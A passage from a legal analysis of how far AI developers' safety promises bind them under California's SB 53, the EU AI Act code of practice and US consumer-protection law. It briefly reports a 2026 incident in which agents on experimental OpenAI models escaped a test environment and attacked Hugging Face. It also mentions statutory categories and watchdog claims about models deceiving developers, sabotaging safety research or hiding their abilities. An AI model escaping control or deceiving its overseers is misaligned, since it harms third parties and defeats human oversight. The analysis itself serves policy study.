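The statute also leaves unclear when a change takes effect. A developer might decide on Monday to drop a test, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later. It could argue that it complied with the framework as amended, and that the 30-day period for publishing changes would have little purpose if they took effect only on publication. The attorney general could reply that the developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so the old text binds it until the new one appears. The developer's argument fits the 30-day rule better,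 but the attorney general's is closer to the purpose of the law.

That purpose appears in the findings at the start of SB 53, which resemble the recitals of an EU regulation. One finding refers to giving the government and the public "timely and accurate information", which supports the attorney general's reading. The statute also expressly instructs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, so a Californian judge faced with an unclear provision would have to do roughly what the Court of Justice did with Recital 71.

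SB 53's findings also state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But no operative section of the law requires due care, so the attorney general can't seek a penalty under SB 53 merely because a developer was careless.

### What lawmakers removed

SB 53 followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required outside audits and prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever its developer had promised. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), penalties for harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences.

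SB 53 was much narrower from the start, and lawmakers narrowed it further in response to opponents. According to the committee's analysis of 11 September 2025, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. They also added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which leaves out many of the outside experts who test models.

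An earlier version of the bill would also have made developers publish their risk assessments for models they use only internally. Under the final law, developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

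The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still thought the law too strict. They complained that a developer could owe $1 million for a "possible paperwork error", and asked for at least 60 days to correct a breach before facing a penalty. They also objected to the revenue threshold, because a small company can build a dangerous model. This second objection is stronger, since a developer's revenue is a poor measure of what its model can do. In their complaint about paperwork, the groups overlooked that $1 million is the maximum penalty and that the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

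Lawmakers kept the duty to comply. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote to the committee that without it developers "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes to compete. The duty only partly addresses that concern, because a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and differ mainly in their deadlines and audits.

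| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Large frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Required |
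| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

New York's lawmakers also reduced their penalties. The version that both houses passed in 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Californian committee. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the maximum for a first violation is now $1 million.

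The most important difference is that Illinois requires audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to do so. A developer that operates nationwide will probably use much the same framework in every state, so an auditor in Illinois might find a breach that also matters in California. But California's attorney general would still have to obtain the evidence and decide to sue.

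Three bills proposed in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would each create a federal regulator that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by 4 December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

A different federal law could still displace SB 53, which expressly does not apply where federal law takes precedence over (pre-empts) it. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, which could matter for companies that supply models to the armed forces. Within California, SB 53 overrides any rules on developers' management of catastrophic risk that cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025.

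### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first model classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that this classification required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

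Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's response that its framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. The company conceded the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It added that the model had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests and that its internal experts agreed.

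The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks". That phrase is awkward for OpenAI but not decisive, because according to the same passage a user can steer the model while it works.

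If high cyber risk alone triggered the safeguards, OpenAI broke its framework and its tests of autonomy are irrelevant. If autonomy was also necessary, the attorney general would have to show that the model had it, or that OpenAI had not assessed it as the framework required.

OpenAI's clarification in the safety report is weak evidence of what the framework meant, because the company wrote it for the release in dispute. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they tend to be cautious about imposing penalties under unclear rules. If the clarification changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the amended framework and justify the change within 30 days.

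The two sides were arguing about the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI did not publish its separate Frontier Governance Framework until May. In the reply Nolan reports, OpenAI disputed what the words required, not whether the law made them binding. In a similar dispute now, the attorney general would first have to show that the document OpenAI wrote to satisfy the law contains or incorporates the relevant promise.

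The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI violated SB 53 or on any other case under the law.

### The lawsuits after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

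According to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

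That allegation resembles a claim under SB 53, but the complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. SB 53 could still matter, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes. SB 53's penalty section provides only for money, while the older laws let Bonta ask for more. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

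OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour, including by publishing technical and independent reports. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Similar failures at other developers might make the lawsuit look selective, but they wouldn't show that OpenAI kept its promises.

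It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack under SB 53. The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk only if the risk meets the law's definition. The attack might fall into another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Before the bill passed, lawmakers limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

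Private groups have also sued under the unfair competition law rather than relying on SB 53's penalty. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profit groups ask a San Francisco court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. SB 53 doesn't prevent this, because it preserves rights and remedies under other laws. The groups must still meet the unfair competition law's requirements, which would not have applied if SB 53 had let them sue under it directly.

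### Is a self-written duty worth enforcing?

The most serious weakness of SB 53 is that nobody routinely checks whether developers follow their frameworks. Developers must publish a report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, and the public can compare this report with the framework. But developers write these reports themselves and may redact them to protect trade secrets or security. A framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require the developer to hire any.

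*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law's general design. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can verify their claims. The report argues that this approach produces information for later laws without fixing rules that may soon be out of date. One contributor has since joined Anthropic and one adviser OpenAI, but the report acknowledges the law's limits. It calls for stronger evaluation and for giving the state enough information about serious incidents.

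So far, the evidence supports the critics on verification. Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little beyond public material, redacted messages and "self-serving blog posts". If that is accurate, even the state's chief law enforcement officer struggled to find out what happened after a widely reported attack. He would be even less likely to discover a skipped test that harmed nobody, unless an employee reported it. The requirement to keep unredacted documents for five years helps only once an investigator knows what to ask for.

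A second objection is that developers choose their own obligations. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the minimum under SB 53 as basically a voluntary safety plan of the company's choice, which it may change but not violate or lie about. Defenders can answer that a specific framework is still useful because customers and rival companies can see who promises less. This is a reasonable defence of the law as a first step, but it doesn't help people harmed by a model whose developer fully followed a weak framework.

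A third objection is that Californians cannot sue a developer they suspect of breaking its framework. CK could take her credit agency to court herself, but they can only complain to the attorney general, who may not act. Leaving enforcement to one public office protects developers from numerous lawsuits over technical errors and can lead to more consistent decisions, but it also makes enforcement depend on that office's budget and priorities. Attorney General Bonta at least seems interested. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits".

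### The sample promise under SB 53

The hypothetical developer released a model before finishing its biological weapons test so that it could keep up with a competitor. If it is large enough for SB 53 to require a framework, whether state law binds it to its promise depends on how the promise is worded and which document contains it.

| Draft | In the compliance framework | Only in a voluntary policy |
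|---|---|---|
| Aim | Violation only if the developer did not really try | Violation only if it misled people about having the aim |
| Firm promise | Violation | Violation only if the promise was misleading and the good-faith exception does not apply |
| Firm promise with a revision clause | Violation, unless it published a new version first | As for the firm promise, but harder to prove |

The draft that states an aim is the safest for the developer. The developer only has to make a genuine attempt, and the attorney general would need something like internal messages to show that it never intended to finish the test. But a framework that contained only aims might not count as a framework, because aims alone are hardly protocols, and SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols".

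If the developer's compliance framework contains the firm promise, the developer violates SB 53 by releasing the model. Neither the competitor's release nor the developer's good faith is a defence. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of release, so it must either disclose that the test is unfinished or risk a second violation by hiding it.

The revision clause gives the developer almost nothing extra in the compliance framework, because SB 53 already lets any developer amend its framework. The clause may even leave the developer worse off, because it allows changes "by publishing a new version". The developer therefore has to publish before it releases the model, whereas the statute might have given it 30 days to publish.

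If the promise appears only in a voluntary policy, the developer will argue that the duty to comply applies only to its compliance framework. The attorney general could answer that SB 53 defines a framework by its content, not its title, so a voluntary policy with tests and safeguards qualifies. The developer probably has the better argument if it has published a complete compliance framework and kept the two documents separate, as Anthropic does. OpenAI would find this argument harder to make because its compliance framework refers readers to its voluntary policy.

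If the duty to comply doesn't apply, only the rule against misleading statements remains. A developer would be protected if it meant the promise and had reasonable grounds to think it could keep it, but not if it already planned to skip the test whenever a competitor released a model first. A sincere developer could still violate the rule by leaving the promise on its website after releasing the untested model, although the attorney general would have to argue that this amounts to making the statement again.

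## What legal force does the EU's code of practice for AI models have?

The EU's AI Act imposes broad duties on developers directly, whereas California's SB 53 makes large developers follow frameworks they write themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary document that describes one way to fulfil the Act's duties. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act but not merely for breaking the code, though a broken commitment may be good evidence of a breach.

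### The duties in the Act

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 applies to providers, the companies that develop these models and put them on the EU market. They must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

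Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could lead to large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

These duties bind every provider, but Article 55 does not specify which tests to run, how much risk to accept or what level of security is adequate. Someone who cites the code can therefore offer it as a way to interpret binding text, whereas a voluntary safety policy usually has no binding text behind it.

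### How Article 56 attaches the code

Codes of practice entered the Act during the trilogue. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. The final law imposes binding duties, and Article 56 provides for codes that explain how to meet them.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, organised the drafting. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The experts published three drafts and a final version without a formal vote. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, declared the code adequate on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began to apply.

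A provider that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. When the European Commission invited signatures, it said it would focus its enforcement for signatories on "monitoring their adherence to the code". The Commission can also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A signature signals only an "intent to adhere", but in its *General FAQ* the Commission asks that the person signing have authority "to bind the provider".

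A provider that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission has suggested that such a provider compare its measures with those in the code, and has warned that the provider may receive more requests for information. But signing does not guarantee that a provider complies. Only a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance. European standards bodies draft these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission had not requested one for these models when the code came out.

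Until July 2026, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that puts a law into effect, and give it "general validity within the Union". That might have made the code the only accepted way to comply, even for companies that had not signed it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed this power. According to its Recital 41, codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of compliance.

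The amendment removed the procedure for approving codes from Article 56 but left a reference to an "approved" code in Article 53(4). A court would very likely read "approved" as "assessed as adequate", because the word can bear that meaning and Recital 41 states that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. On a stricter reading, even signatories could now have to prove their compliance in some other way. Recital 41 also cites Article 54(2), which concerns providers' representatives in the EU, apparently by mistake for Article 55(2).

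### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now demand documents and information (Article 91) and obtain access to a model to evaluate it (Article 92). Under Article 93 it can order a provider to comply or to reduce a serious systemic risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, roughly 300 times the most California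 can seek for one violation of SB 53.

Article 101 lists what the Commission can fine, and breaking the code is not on the list. A signatory can therefore openly stop following a measure without committing an offence, provided that it still complies with the Act. But the list does include failing to answer a request for information, and Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can punish this failure on its own. The list also includes giving false answers, such as telling the Commission that the signatory still follows a measure it has secretly dropped.

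The July 2026 amendment added powers over AI systems, the products that companies build on models, and left the existing powers over models unchanged. Where one company makes both the model and the product, as with many chatbots, the AI Office now generally supervises the product too and can inspect the company's premises in the EU.

During an investigation of such a product, the company can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and fine the company if it breaks them. Article 93 already lets the Commission make binding any commitments that a model provider offers to address a systemic risk. A developer that wants to end an investigation could therefore turn a promise from its own safety policy into a legal duty, and could no longer use a revision clause to escape that promise.

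### One commitment, layer by layer

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, is specific to models with systemic risk. It has its own recitals, followed by ten commitments, each with more detailed measures. For example, signatories must write a safety framework like the one OpenAI summarises in its Frontier Governance Framework.

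In the code's recitals, signatories agree in advance that its commitments should be interpreted according to their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. This approach is closer to the method by which the Court of Justice found the right to an explanation than to Anthropic's voluntary policy, which leaves interpretation to one of the company's own employees.

Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk, is an example of how the layers fit together. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses it in detail.

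| Layer | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Article 55 of the Act | A binding duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, without naming anyone to do it |
| Recitals of the chapter | Interpretation by purpose, and effort in proportion to the risk |
| Commitment 8 | Clear responsibilities, appropriate resources and a healthy risk culture |
| Measure 8.1 | Four responsibilities to allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance |
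| Measure 8.2 | Staff, money, information and computing power for the people responsible |
| Measure 8.3 | Steps to make sure that these people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk |

Suppose a developer makes its head of product responsible both for releasing models and for monitoring their risks. It would be hard to call this a breach of Article 55 by itself, and the arrangement might count as "clear" under Commitment 8. But Measure 8.1 is more demanding. The code presumes a company has fulfilled it if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. This developer would have to persuade the AI Office that its arrangement works equally well. The recital on proportionality might help a small company whose model posed less risk, but not a frontier developer.

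In its report on Commitment 8, the Commission interprets the text as lawyers interpret statutes. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and purpose, and the principle that a provision should have a practical effect. It also writes that providers "are required to define clear responsibilities", although only signatories have agreed to do so. That wording makes a voluntary text sound like a law, but the report is useful to a company that wants to know what the AI Office may expect.

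### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also signed, but no Chinese developer was in that first group. Google signed despite its concern that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It therefore had to demonstrate by other means that it met the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

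Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, also complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. If the code does go beyond the Act, Meta need not match the parts that do. The Commission's assessment means that the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, but a company might still meet those duties by doing less. However, Meta has to make that case to the Commission, which endorsed the code.

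### What EU courts do with soft law

The Court of Justice ruled on the legal effect of non-binding texts in *Grimaldi* (C-322/88, 1989). An Italian who had worked in Belgium wanted compensation for a hand condition that was not on Belgium's list of occupational diseases. He relied on recommendations in which the Commission had asked member states to recognise more of these diseases. The Court held that recommendations cannot create rights that people can enforce in national courts, but that those courts must take recommendations into consideration, especially when they help to interpret national law or supplement binding EU provisions.

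In *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P, 2018), Belgium sought to annul a Commission recommendation on protecting people who gamble online. Advocate General Bobek thought the Court should hear the challenge because soft law can put real pressure on those it addresses. The Court disagreed. It found from the recommendation's wording, content, purpose and context that it was not intended to be binding, so Belgium could not have it annulled.

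Three years later, in *Fédération bancaire française* (C-911/19), the Court left open another way to challenge soft law. French banks objected to guidelines from the European Banking Authority on how banks should design and monitor their products. The Court again ruled out an action for annulment, but held that a national court could ask it whether the guidelines were valid. It then found that the authority had stayed within its powers.

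The code differs from all three texts because independent experts wrote it, not an EU institution, but a court could probably still consider it. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), the Court agreed to interpret a harmonised standard that a private body had written. It stressed that the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the drafting and that EU law gave the standard its effects. The AI Office similarly chose the code's authors, organised their work and endorsed the result. A company could reply that the code, unlike the standard, creates no presumption of compliance, but that difference bears more on how much weight the code deserves than on whether a court may consider it.

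*Grimaldi* would probably apply, since the code supplements binding provisions. The ruling would have limited practical effect, however, because only the Commission enforces Articles 53 and 55, and challenges to its decisions go to the EU's own courts. National judges would mainly encounter the code in private disputes, for example when a business customer argues that a developer failed to meet the Act's standards.

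A different line of cases may matter more in a dispute between the Commission and a developer. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005), a case about a cartel of pipe manufacturers, the Court held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will set fines, and can't depart from them without reasons compatible with equal treatment and legitimate expectations. A signatory that had faithfully followed the code could argue that the same principle prevents the Commission from punishing it without warning. The code would then limit the Commission's discretion, although signatories could still leave it.

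Meta would struggle to have the code annulled, given the judgment on online gambling. Meta could instead wait for the Commission to make a decision against it, then argue that the Commission had demanded more than the Act allows. The code would carry less weight than a recital in interpreting the Act there, because the experts finished it a year after lawmakers adopted the Act.

### The first months of enforcement

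According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

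The requests followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and several similar incidents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By early December it had not announced a fine against any model provider.

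The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. It chairs a taskforce of signatories, which the European Commission says is meant to ensure that the code is applied coherently. Signatories can therefore regularly discuss the meaning of their commitments with the office that supervises them, an advantage Meta lacks because it has not signed the code.

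### Binding in disguise, or too loose to enforce?

Some critics of the code argue that companies have no real choice about following it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as voluntary but also as the "default and straightforward means" of demonstrating compliance. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that the AI Office expected companies to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If this account of the AI Office's requests is accurate, the office measures even non-signatories against the code, although the AI Act requires them only to comply with its articles.

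Companies are under real pressure to follow the code, but they have no legal duty to do so. Meta could refuse to sign without breaking the law, and xAI could sign only one chapter. Since July 2026 the Commission has also had no power to give the code general validity. A company that departs from the code has to explain itself, which takes time and legal fees, but its explanation can be accepted. The claim that the code is binding in practice would be much stronger if the Commission treated a departure from it as sufficient proof of a breach of Article 55.

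The other criticism is that the code leaves too much to the companies. Signatories write their own frameworks and set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, a weakness the code shares with SB 53. But the AI Office has powers to address this that California's attorney general lacks under SB 53. It receives the signatories' unredacted frameworks, can test a model itself, and can order a company to reduce a serious risk even if the company has fully followed its own framework.

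It is less certain that the AI Office has the staff to do this. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise these models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complaining that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources but doesn't specify an amount. For now, the lack of staff seems a greater obstacle than the loose wording of the code.

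The hypothetical developer that skipped its biological weapons test would be in more legal trouble in the EU than in California. Article 55 requires it to evaluate a model with systemic risk whatever it has promised, so it makes little difference whether the developer stated an aim, made a firm promise or made a promise with a revision clause. If the developer signed the code, it also agreed to assess the risk from biological weapons and to report on the model to the AI Office before release. If it did not sign, it could argue that other tests were adequate, but it could not justify skipping the evaluation on the grounds that a competitor had released a model first.

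The developer would be in a stronger legal position if it had kept the model inside the company. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and Uuk cites *New York Times* reporting that this made enforcement unclear in the case of the Hugging Face attack. The code covers a model's whole life, including development, but the Commission can only fine breaches of the Act. If the exemption applies, the Commission cannot enforce a signatory's commitment to follow the code during internal testing.

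## Can a broken safety promise count as a misleading statement?

A developer that breaks a voluntary safety promise may be liable under consumer and investor laws on misleading statements, which are much older than any AI statute. Liability under these laws depends on whether the company's words misled customers or investors, not on whether the promise was binding. California's SB 53 has its own rule on false statements about catastrophic risk, but the consumer and investor laws apply to companies of every kind and to almost any subject.

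### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, a company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC restated this test for AI companies in July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026).

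The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any customer believed the claim. It presumes that express claims are material and also treats claims about health or safety as material.

A customer might well prefer a developer that promises to test for the worst dangers first. A developer could object that a promise about biological weapons has little to do with its customers' own safety, since someone who pays for a chatbot to draft emails is in no more danger from such a weapon than a neighbour who has never used one. But people often choose products for reasons that don't affect them personally, and the FTC regularly acts against companies that falsely label goods "Made in USA".

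A promise, unlike a statement of fact, usually misleads people only if the company never meant to keep it or goes on publishing it after breaking it.

### How privacy policies became enforceable

In the 1990s no general US law required websites to publish a privacy policy, so these policies were as voluntary as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, told users that it would not share certain personal details without their permission. In 1998 the FTC accused the company of passing those details to marketers, and GeoCities settled. The FTC could rely on the difference between what the company said and what it did, so it did not need a law that gave users a right to privacy.

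The FTC has since brought many similar cases, but most settled, so judges have tested the theory less often than its long use suggests.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its most common way of obtaining refunds for consumers. A typical case ends with an order that prohibits further misrepresentation, often for 20 years. A company that breaks the order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A first case might therefore cost an AI developer little money, but it would make misdescribing its safety practices again much riskier.

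Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading courses, promised in its privacy policy not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. It rented the information out anyway, and some weeks later rewrote the policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC alleged that the company had deceived customers and had unfairly applied the new policy to information it had already collected. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The case shows that rewriting a policy doesn't necessarily cure a broken promise.

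### The FTC's attitude to AI companies

Sayyed (2026), in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, says it is settled that Section 5 applies to AI products. The comments cite four recent cases, against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv and Workado, all of which concerned verifiable claims. Workado, for example, advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged in 2025 that it was right only 53% of the time on general text.

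None of these cases was about a safety policy. In September 2025 the FTC did ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. But three months later it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. The FTC was evidently still willing to punish false claims about what an AI product can do, but wary of restricting the technology itself.

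In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on a different subject, what it calls the "suppression of accuracy", in which a developer steers a model's answers away from what users reasonably expect. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026) explains that an executive order had directed the FTC to say how Section 5 applies when developers alter answers because of state laws. Obeying a state law would not be a defence, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement*.

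The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) could give developers a new reason to publish safety policies. In it, the agency accepts that a company may avoid deceiving people by truthfully describing the aims of its model. A developer whose model refuses questions about pathogens could point to a policy that disclosed those refusals. But the same policy could count against the developer if it was untrue.

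### The states' suits against OpenAI

Most US states have their own consumer protection laws modelled on Section 5, and state attorneys general have used these laws against OpenAI more readily than the FTC has used Section 5. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) describes a ten-count complaint that also seeks to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

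On 14 October eight more states each sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with its users and win their trust, and that it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They also allege that OpenAI made misleading statements by presenting ChatGPT as safe without adequately disclosing risks it knew about, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

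*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, as saying, "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans." In the same article, OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". It also wanted states to adopt policies for the whole industry, not only for one company.

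OpenAI's remark about perfection hints at a legal defence, that a reasonable consumer doesn't take "safe" to mean that nothing can ever go wrong. The states' better argument is that if OpenAI knew of particular dangers to teenagers and didn't disclose them, its general assurance could mislead even parents who never expected perfection.

The suits were still at an early stage in the autumn of 2026. In September, a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, argued that OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). The eight other states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want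 to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values.

A judge who finds that OpenAI misled parents about a chatbot could order it to tell the truth or add protections for children. Using a law about consumer sales to restrict research on future models, as the last demand would require, would be a much larger step.

These nine suits are mainly about how safe a product is, which is hard to measure. California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face is closer to a case about a broken safety promise, because the state's attorney general alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure, well-monitored environments. A court can compare that assurance with what happened in July 2026. California's unfair competition law prohibits "fraudulent" business practices, and California courts ask only whether the public was likely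 to be deceived.

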